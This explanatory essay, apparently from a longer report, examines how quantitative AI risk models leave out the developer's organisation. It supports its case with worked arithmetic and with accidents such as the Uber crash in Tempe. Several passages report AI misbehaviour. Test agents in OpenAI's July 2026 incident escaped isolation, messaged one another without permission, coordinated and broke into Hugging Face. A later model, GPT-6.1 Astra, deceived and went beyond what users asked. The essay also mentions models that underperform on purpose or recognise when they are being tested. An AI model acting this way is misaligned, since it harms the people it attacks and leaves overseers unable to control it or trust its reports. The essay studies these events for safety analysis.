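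Murray, Barrett and colleagues object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that these tests measure a source of risk and not the risk itself. A capability score doesn't show who would attack, whom they would target or how much harm would follow. Developers also tend to state their thresholds in words. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that two assessors could easily apply differently.

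In the chat service example, a capability evaluation would show whether the model can give correct instructions for making the dangerous substance, but not how often the model answers a harmful request, how often the filter misses the answer, or whether anybody repairs the filter after an update breaks it.

The developer's organisation affects every stage of this process, but the score doesn't show its influence. Models often do better when testers give them better tools and more attempts, so a hurried team can record a score below the threshold for a model whose abilities are above it. The company also chooses the threshold and carries out the promised precautions. If it changed the threshold after a model had crossed it, it would repeat what NASA did with the cracked turbine blades. Even careful testers can get a misleadingly low score, because models now distinguish tests from real use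 more often, as Bengio and colleagues report.

### Inspecting a finished model

A company that buys an AI model often can't find out how the seller built it. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, who work at IBM Research, propose in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) that the buyer assess the model the way a home inspector assesses a house. They later published a version for lawyers and policymakers under the same title in the *Seton Hall Journal of Legislation and Public Policy* (2025).

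At a minimum, the assessor only has to send the model inputs and examine its outputs. The measurements cover five kinds of risk:

- inaccurate or uncertain predictions
- unfair treatment of some groups
- leaks of personal information
- manipulation by attackers
- decisions that people can't understand

For each kind, the assessor chooses one or more metrics, compares the results with limits that suit the intended use, and may combine them into a summary score. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Researchers have proposed more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and Piorkowski and colleagues warn that a summary score can hide critical information.

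The result includes no accident scenarios and no probability that anyone comes to harm, so it is not a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. The method is meant for buyers who have no access to the developers, so it deliberately leaves out the organisation. Piorkowski and colleagues think the best way to reduce risk is to govern a model through its whole life, from design to monitoring after release, and they offer their measurements as an addition to that governance.

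The comparison with house inspection also shows a limit of the method, since an inspector's report describes the house on the day of the visit. At Texas City it would have been more useful to know how technicians maintained their instruments during the rest of the year. An AI service can change even faster than a refinery, because the company running it can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools the day after the assessment.

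### Scenarios in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and others, stays closer to nuclear practice. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors start from four categories of features: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how these features could lead to harm, and also work backwards from the harm. They look for hazards both from systems that do something badly and from systems that do it too well.

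For the likelihood of a scenario, Wisakanto and co-authors suggest this formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood, so they don't have to give exact probabilities. They also choose from six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A matrix turns each pair of likelihood and severity into one of ten risk levels, and the assessors collect the results in a report card.

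None of the four categories describes the developer, but its conduct can still influence the last two probabilities in the formula. Misuse is less likely if the company checks who its customers are and closes abusive accounts, and harm is less likely if it quickly warns the people in danger. An assessor who thinks well of the company may therefore choose a lower band. Because the method requires assessors to document their assumptions, a careful assessor would record that opinion, although the form has no line for it.

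Broad bands also partly hide the effect of a badly run organisation. In the chat service example, overstretched staff made the true risk about three times the analyst's estimate. If each band covered a factor of ten, a threefold error would put only about half of estimates in the wrong band.

### From test scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI take the calculation furthest. Their six steps are to choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, select tests that indicate how much AI would add to it, have experts translate test results into changes in risk, and combine the results by simulation. They developed the method on cyberattacks, where the types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 combinations. They kept only a small set that were plausible, common in past data or likely to change because of AI.

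Each scenario has four factors, and the expected damage per year is their product:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software. Here is an invented example for one kind of attack:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
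|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $52.8 million |

No factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the expected damage rises to more than two and a half times its old level.

The "without AI" figures come largely from past incidents and statistics. For the figures with AI, the modellers use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts. They show the experts a task from a benchmark and ask what attackers could achieve with a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the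 true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible damages, from which the modellers can state, for example, a 90 percent probability that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

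One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to play five kinds of security expert. The trends in the simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two human expert groups, which is only mildly reassuring because it doesn't show which human group was right. To test whether a human reviewer would notice mistakes in the "without AI" estimates, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This test involved only one expert and didn't check whether he would notice missing causes.

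The four factors describe attackers and their victims but not the developer. The experts imagine criminals with full access to a model of a given ability. Criminals' actual access depends on how well the developer trains the model to refuse, checks its customers and protects the model from theft. Murray and colleagues would deal with these safeguards in a later step, by measuring how well the safeguards work and comparing the result with what a risk threshold requires. Much of the harm from a badly run company would come through weakened safeguards, because a single staff shortage could weaken several at once.

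The mathematics already has places for missing causes. Suppose that attackers can get into a network by two independent routes, which work with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

An analyst can add a "leak", the probability that attackers get in by some route nobody has listed. With a leak of 0.05, the result becomes

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.316

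The leak serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. A leak could cover an unlisted event, such as an employee selling access to the model. For a lasting condition that makes several steps worse, the modellers would need to include a shared cause. They already recommend this for the attacker's skill, which affects many steps of an attack. They could represent the developer's organisation in the same way.

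Murray and colleagues come close to counting organisational factors when they discuss the tests. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, because they make too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other quantity in the calculation. Testing effort is largely an organisational factor, since it depends on deadlines, staffing and whether anyone benefits from a low score. But they leave this uncertainty for future work, and their results assume the tests are accurate.

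### A network for thresholds

Jackson and Raman, who also led the workshop paper, wrote *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) with four others. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and their influences on one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but to add up the steps of particular attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds* models the wider set of causes that determine whether a threat becomes intolerable.

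The inputs are the diagram and the probabilities in its tables, many of which have to come from experts. The calculation combines them to give the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that regulators or developers have set in advance. Crossing it could trigger a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment.

Of these tools, this one has the most obvious place for the organisation, because safeguards and defences are already variables in the network. An analyst could add the state of the company as another variable that affects how well they work. The earlier calculation for the chat service was in effect a small network of this kind, in which "staff overstretched" influenced both "model answers" and "filter misses it".

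Adding organisational factors to a Bayesian network means estimating more probabilities. If a variable has five causes that are each either present or absent, its table needs 32 probabilities, one for every combination. A sixth cause doubles that to 64. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent how a good record leads to complacency, which then worsens the record.

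The experts at the workshop raised a broader version of the same problem. Five quantities have ten possible correlations between them, and ten quantities have 45. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. They add that modelling a dependence can introduce new quantities so uncertain that the modelling is no longer useful. This is the best practical reason for leaving the organisation out. But omitting a shared cause has the same effect on the result as assuming it makes no difference, and few analysts would defend that assumption.

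### How good is the evidence of omission?

The tools described so far are a selection, and others might include the organisation. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) looked for publications whose mathematical expression for risk contained an explicit term for the interplay of people, technology and organisation, and found none. The engineers, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and a preprint server with combinations of phrases such as "AI risk evaluation" and "socio-technical safety". They kept only peer-reviewed papers, standards and authoritative reports.

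The review was small and, in the engineers' words, "targeted rather than exhaustive". They name eleven sources (four international standards, two textbooks and five papers or reports) but don't say how many documents their search returned. They focused mainly on AI that advises human operators in dangerous industrial work, such as fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. Most of the tools for frontier models were outside their sample.

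A document can address organisations without including an organisational term in its formula. One of the standards that Flehmig and colleagues consulted, ISO/IEC 42001, is about how an organisation should manage AI. One of the textbooks, by Dan Hendrycks, multiplies the probability and severity of each hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, both of which could partly reflect how well a company is run. Flehmig and colleagues concede that organisational attributes can already influence the ordinary risk equation through the probabilities that analysts choose. They propose a new variable because they worry that analysts will neglect influences that have no symbol in the equation. Their search therefore shows that explicit organisational terms are missing from a small but sensible sample, not that assessors ignore organisations.

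A review may also leave out organisational matters because it has too much to cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unresolved problems at each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. To keep the scope manageable, it leaves out communication and consultation, monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, though a later version may add them. These ongoing activities support every stage, and they are much of what had broken down at Texas City.

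The omission is only partial, since Ziosi and colleagues say a developer should describe relevant features of the organisation at the planning stage. They also warn that a short list of problems in an area does not mean the area is less important.

The workshop paper has the fullest discussion of institutions. In its governance section, Jackson and colleagues consider who should build, maintain and check risk models, how much to disclose and to whom, and how to protect people who reveal a danger before anyone has a remedy. Participants agreed that one organisation shouldn't both provide services to a developer and audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, with outsiders free to challenge them. Jackson and colleagues also recognise that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems, which is the problem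 Feynman found in NASA's estimates.

The paper treats institutions as the authors, keepers and users of a risk model. These roles affect whether the estimate is honest, but they leave open whether the developer runs its safeguards well. The paper's closing list of research priorities doesn't include making the developer's organisation a variable in the calculation. Participants did propose an independent body through which companies could share safety information, which could help supply the data for such a variable. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

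### Can component scores establish safety?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think the problem is more fundamental than a missing variable. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two classes. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers and roads.

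They argue that safety is a property of a whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Even when every component works as specified, the way components interact can cause harm. They class benchmark scores and resistance to manipulated inputs as properties of components. Responsible design requires both, but these properties cannot establish safety on their own. They want engineers to treat social and organisational dynamics as a primary concern instead of an addition to the technical work.

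One of their examples is a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this.

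An organisation can also respond to a useful warning from a risk calculation by changing the calculation. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test with the bank's risk models and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger its bond portfolio. In response, the risk department changed the model's assumptions about interest rates and income from deposits. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

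One clear case is enough to prove that good component scores don't guarantee a safe system, but it takes more evidence to find out how often systems with good scores turn out to be unsafe. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons mostly from known disasters, so they can't tell how many organisations have the same rushed or secretive habits and never suffer one. They call the validation of governance practices a critical open problem, and note that there is little research on whether the documents now common in AI, such as descriptions of models and datasets, improve safety.

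They also would not be satisfied if modellers simply added culture to a network, and they warn against treating culture as a part to install, like an operating system. They distinguish safety from risk management. In their account, safety engineers try to prevent defined losses under all the conditions they can foresee, while risk managers accept some losses if the probability is low enough.

Part of the disagreement is about which harms matter. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, especially when such questions draw attention away from existing systems and the people they harm now. Jackson and colleagues focus on catastrophic misuse and some forms of losing control of AI, so the two groups are partly discussing different subjects. But the argument about components doesn't depend on Kroll and colleagues' view of which harms matter.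 Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted biological weapons can accept that a benchmark score doesn't establish safety.

Kroll and colleagues accept some uses of numbers. Their best example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If failures exceed the limit, engineers can delay new features. Kroll and colleagues argue that the budget works because managers committed to it in advance and made it hard to override. A capability threshold needs the same commitment, and testing the model can't show whether managers have made it.

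### What the numbers are good for

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make many of the points that Kroll and colleagues would later make. They regard safety as a property of the whole system and treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its result. But they think numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the step where a safeguard would help most, state how uncertain an estimate is, and check it against later data. Murray and colleagues stress the value of checking estimates against data, since a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to prove wrong. If modellers instead predict a tenfold increase and the damage figures don't change, they have to re-examine their model.

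Numbers also make omissions easier to find. Because Murray and colleagues wrote down that their leak is zero, a critic can object and try another value. A committee that simply judges a model acceptable may have overlooked the same routes to harm and left no record of the omission. Stating assumptions helps only if people read them as well as the result. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones, and that quantitative estimates aren't necessarily more accurate than other kinds.

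The modellers' claim that they can compare safeguards needs more qualification. Suppose the chat company must choose between an automatic filter that misses 1 harmful answer in 100 and a team of human reviewers. In tests, with enough staff, the reviewers miss only 1 in 200, so they look twice as good. When they are overstretched, they miss 1 in 20. If that happens a fifth of the time, their average is

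0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014

That is worse than the filter, which depends less on how many people are on shift.

Participants in the workshop hoped to guard against errors by using several risk models at once. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with very different estimates of damage may still identify the same safeguards as best, and they take such agreement as a good sign. This is true when the models have different weaknesses, but if all of them leave out the developer's staffing, they could all give the same wrong result for the human reviewers.

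## How far off can an AI risk estimate be when the organisation is missing?

In the chat service example, the true risk was about three times the analyst's estimate of 1 in 10,000 because staff were overstretched a tenth of the time. The estimate was too low even though each safeguard's average failure rate, 1 in 100, was correct. The error can be much larger when the bad periods are rarer but worse. Suppose the company spends 5 percent of its time, about 18 days a year, rushing to launch a product. On those days, staff skip checks and each safeguard fails 15 percent of the time. These figures are made up for illustration.

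### Two safeguards in a rushed company

The rushed days contribute 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 to each safeguard's average failure rate. The average is 0.01, so the other 95 percent of the time must contribute the remaining 0.0025. On ordinary days, each safeguard therefore fails at a rate of

0.0025 / 0.95 = 0.00263, or about 0.26 percent

Assume that harmful requests arrive steadily through the year, and that the two failures really are independent within each kind of day. The chance that both safeguards fail is then

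rushed days: 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225

ordinary days: 0.00263 × 0.00263 = 0.0000069

Weighting each result by how often that kind of day occurs gives

0.05 × 0.0225 + 0.95 × 0.0000069 = 0.001125 + 0.0000066 = 0.00113

That is about 1 in 880, or 11 times the analyst's figure.

The gap widens with every safeguard that the rush affects. If the company adds a third one with the same failure rates, the independent calculation gives 0.01³, or 1 in a million. The true figure is

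0.05 × 0.15³ + 0.95 × 0.00263³ = 0.00016875 + 0.00000002 = 0.00016877

That is about 1 in 5,900, or roughly 170 times as high. The third safeguard cuts the risk less than sevenfold, whereas the analyst would credit it with a hundredfold cut.

The reason is that the model and the filter tend to fail on the same days. Three-quarters of the model's failures happen on rushed days (0.0075 out of 0.01), so an answer that got past the model probably reaches the filter on a rushed day. The filter's chance of missing that answer is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.00263, or about 1 in 9, although its average over the year is 1 in 100. More than 99 percent of the double failures happen on the 18 rushed days.

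How large the error is depends heavily on how bad the rushed days are. In every row of this table, each safeguard still fails 1 time in 100 on average and the company is still rushed 5 percent of the time:

| Failure rate on rushed days | Failure rate on ordinary days | True risk with two safeguards, compared with the independent estimate | With three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | the same | the same |
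| 5% | 0.79% | 1.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 10% | 0.53% | 5.3 times | 50 times |
| 15% | 0.26% | 11 times | 169 times |
| 20% | 0% | 20 times | 400 times |

The analyst in this example had correct averages. Testers who happened to work only on ordinary days would instead measure a failure rate of 0.26 percent for each safeguard and calculate a combined risk of about 1 in 144,000. The true risk would be more than 160 times as high.

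Dependence between safeguards can also lower the risk. If staff watch the filter more closely whenever they know the model is misbehaving, the two safeguards fail together less often than 1 time in 10,000. Where either failure alone causes the damage, as with an OR gate, a tendency to fail together makes damage slightly less likely. With the numbers above, the chance that at least one safeguard fails drops from 1.99 percent to 1.89 percent. The large errors arise where a company relies on several safeguards to back each other up.

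### Why modellers assume independence anyway

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their objection to the independence assumption with the example of a cyberattack. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together. By the same arithmetic, if an attacker's ability varies, the chance of completing every step is higher than the product of the average chances.

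The argument for keeping the assumption is mostly practical, since someone would have to estimate every added correlation, usually from sparse data. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are sparse, because it can make a result look precise while leaving it highly sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions.

An analyst can represent some of this dependence with fewer numbers by modelling a shared cause. For ten safeguards that all fail more often when the company is in a rush, the analyst needs the share of time spent rushing and a second failure rate for each safeguard, which makes eleven extra numbers that hardly anyone has measured. In the table, raising the failure rate during a rush from 5 to 20 percent raises the error from under twofold to twentyfold. An analyst who leaves the rush out has in effect chosen the table's top row, which is the least likely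 one for any company whose workload varies. Reporting the result for several rows would be more honest and would take a few minutes.

Another difficulty is that most of the models describe a single moment, with one likely attack against one assumed level of defence. Jackson and colleagues say that modellers could build change over time into the structure, but this would add still more uncertain quantities. The alternative is to keep the models simple and update them often, but participants worried that the field doesn't have the resources to keep up.

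Many of these models may also give only lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Assuming that safeguards fail independently usually lowers the estimate too, so the two errors add up. A low estimate can still help a company choose between safeguards, but it's much less suitable for showing that a risk is below a limit.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

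The car had two safeguards against such a collision. The software could detect a pedestrian, and a back-up driver could take over if it didn't respond properly. According to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, the sensors first picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifications of her. The NTSB noted that the driver had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. She had been looking at her phone during the trip.

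The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) describes. It also named five contributing factors, which Visual Expert, a website on human factors, sets out:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber did not supervise its drivers effectively.
- Uber had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.
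- Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The board attributed the first three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. So four of the six causes concern how a company or a state agency did its job.

The car's two safeguards, the software and the back-up driver, were not independent, and Uber's management affected both. A back-up driver's attention depends partly on the software, because long stretches without trouble encourage the driver to stop watching. It also depends on whether anybody checks that the driver is watching. If an analyst had tested drivers in short, closely observed trials and multiplied their failure rate by the software's, the result would have been too low for a driver on a routine trip whose employer supervised her poorly.

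Visual Expert objects that the NTSB accepted the organisational explanation and then blamed the driver anyway. This matters for risk estimates built from accident records, because an analyst who sorts crashes by probable cause will file this one under driver error and might conclude that the best remedy is to find more attentive drivers. But Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman at the time, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

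The NTSB issued six recommendations. One, described in ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019), was for the federal government to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads. In a risk estimate, an outside review is valuable because lapses at the company don't weaken it. But that holds only if the reviewers do their work, and the NTSB had just found that Arizona's officials had not provided enough oversight.

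### OpenAI's tests in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, and a longer technical report explain the company's part in the incident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

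OpenAI protects the models it sells with measures including standing instructions, automatic review of their actions and classifiers that block dangerous requests. It had also invested in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flags anything worrying. None of these safeguards ran on the tests in question. OpenAI had left some of them off deliberately to measure the models' full abilities. Several safeguards were therefore missing at once for a single organisational reason, which was that OpenAI guarded internal tests less closely than its products. A calculation that multiplied the safeguards' failure rates would not have applied to the tests.

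OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems during this kind of test can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company designed this measurement itself after the event, and it covers only one kind of test. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that the same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on how its developer runs it.

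OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved its monitoring for the investigation, using what it had learned from the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

Gaps in coverage can easily matter more than a monitor's accuracy. Suppose that a monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100, but the company runs it on only 80 percent of its work. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, the share that the company misses is

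0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

So about 21 in 100 get through, and a perfect monitor would reduce that only to 20. If the remaining 20 percent of the work is also the most dangerous, as tests of hacking ability may well be, an even larger share gets through.

### Who could stop the tests?

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in. The company's two accounts give this sequence:

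| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
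| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

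OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident. It writes in the shorter of its two accounts that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have". Information reached one part of the company but did not guide decisions in another, as at Texas City and NASA.

On 27 June, the tests continued even though the alert worked, and the remedies are largely about responsibility. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Responders now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA placed on Morton Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. An analyst could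 include this in an event tree by adding a branch for whether anyone stops the work after an alert.

METR found a different failure of independence. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so an analyst could reasonably have treated each test run as an independent trial. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they did things that METR thinks they could not have done alone. Estimating the risk from one agent and multiplying by the number of agents would have missed this. One of the security lessons in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

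The evidence about the company itself comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR agreed to a scope that excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, and whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its report is therefore valuable as evidence of what the agents did but contains little about the management. California's lawsuit and the European inquiries may produce a fuller account of the management.

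Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so the incident cannot be blamed on a uniquely careless company.

### A release that OpenAI called off

Good management can lower the risk at an AI company, as it does at nuclear plants. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

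Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done. Both tested alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A test of ability alone would have given OpenAI no reason to hold the model back, since the company expected it to do more complex work with less help.

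Tests lower the risk only if managers act on them. Suppose that 1 new model in 10 has a serious flaw and that tests detect the flaw 80 percent of the time. In one company, managers cancel the release in 90 percent of the cases where the tests find something. In another, which is under more pressure to launch, they do so in 30 percent. The chance that a new model is both flawed and released is

first company: 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.028

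second company: 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.076

The second company releases flawed models 2.7 times as often as the first, although both use the same tests. If a risk model has no term for the managers' decision, its estimate depends on an unstated assumption about that decision. The estimate will be too high for both companies if the assumption is that flawed models are always released, and too low if it is that a bad test result always stops a release.

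One cancellation doesn't show how often OpenAI would make the same choice. It came two months after the break-in, when the company was under unusual scrutiny, and the public knows about it mainly from the company's own statements. It's also hard to give OpenAI's safety culture a single score, because the company let its tests continue in June but cancelled a major product launch in September. It may have changed in between, or it may handle product releases more carefully than internal tests, much as NASA in the 1980s handled its flight software better than its boosters.

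### The missing forecasts

Neither accident shows how large the error in a real estimate would have been. Measuring it would take two estimates, one with the organisation and one without, as Pence and Mohaghegh propose. Nobody knows what a model that included the organisation would have predicted for Tempe or for OpenAI's tests. It might have given a much higher risk, or the modellers might have rated the company's management as good and made the estimate less accurate.

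The two accidents also have the same limitation as the nuclear event records, since nobody has counted the companies that had distracted drivers or ignored alerts but no accident. Because the release was cancelled, nobody will find out what harm the model would have done.

Analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to check their risk models' predictions against, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. The workshop's participants suggested partial checks, such as varying an uncertain input to see whether the result changes much. The table of failure rates on rushed days is a simple check of this kind. It shows that the organisation could matter a great deal to an estimate, but not how much it matters at any actual company.

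### What goes wrong in the estimate

The cases and the arithmetic point to four distinct errors, and an estimate can have one without the others. The simplest is a wrong level of risk. Suppose a regulator requires the chat service to let through fewer than 1 harmful request in 1,000. The independent estimate of 1 in 10,000 easily meets that limit, but the true figure of 1 in 880 does not. If the service had no rushed days, the true figure would be about 1 in 144,000, and the independent estimate would be 14 times too high.

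An estimate can also rank safeguards wrongly, which may do more damage because companies use rankings to decide what to buy. With the overstretched human reviewers, the mistake lay in the average failure rate, but a ranking can be wrong even when the averages are right. Suppose the chat company has only the model's own refusals and needs a second safeguard. It can run its own filter, which misses 1 answer in 100 on average but gets much worse during a rush. Or it can pay an outside firm whose filter misses 5 in 100 at all times. On paper the company's own filter looks five times better:

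| Second safeguard | Independent estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own filter | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 880 |
| The outside firm's filter | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

In fact the outside filter leaves less than half as much risk. The comparison may also leave out the best option. Adding a third in-house safeguard would cut the company's risk from 1 in 880 to 1 in 5,900, but moving the launch date so that nobody has to rush would cut it to 1 in 144,000. A model with no variable for the rush can't show any benefit from moving the date.

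Comparisons between companies go wrong for a similar reason. A competitor's two safeguards might each fail 2 times in 100, every day of the year. Its independent estimate would be 4 in 10,000, four times the chat company's. But the competitor's estimate would be correct, while the chat company's true risk is about 11 in 10,000. A customer or regulator who compared the two companies' test results would choose the more dangerous service. Incident counts can mislead in the same way, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

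Finally, an estimate can go out of date while the technology stays the same. If staff cuts at the chat company double the rushed time from 5 to 10 percent, the risk of a double failure roughly doubles, to about 1 in 440, with the same model and filter. Policy can change just as fast. In early July, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without chain-of-thought monitoring. By late August, it required monitoring for all tool-use tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. On 28 September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind for their most advanced models.

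An estimate from June would have described practices that OpenAI had abandoned by autumn, and the new practices could weaken again as memory of the incident fades. Even the company's own account soon went out of date. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold, and two days later it restarted a large run that it had paused.

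## Can organisational factors be turned into numbers?

Engineers have been including organisational factors in risk models since at least the early 1990s, mostly for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and airlines. All of their methods produce a number, but it has proved much harder to show that the number is right.

The methods differ in where they bring the organisation into the calculation. Some analysts grade the organisation and adjust the failure probabilities already in the fault tree. Others add the decisions that connect a company's policies to its equipment. The most ambitious analysts model the organisation itself.

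### Adjusting the failure rates

Peters, Morrow and colleagues (2019) call adjusting existing probabilities "twisting knobs" in *Organizational Factors in PRA*, a review from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory. They think analysts could in principle represent many organisational effects this way, by adjusting the probabilities of human errors as well as equipment failures.

BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis) is a clear example. Norwegian researchers developed it for offshore platforms, where leaking oil or gas can catch fire or explode. The analyst starts from the industry's average probability for a failure, such as a technician leaving a valve in the wrong position, and lists the factors that influence it. Each factor gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. The analyst then grades the platform on each factor from A, the best practice in the industry, through C, the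 average, to F, the worst. A multiplier *Q* goes with each grade:

adjusted probability = average probability × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …)

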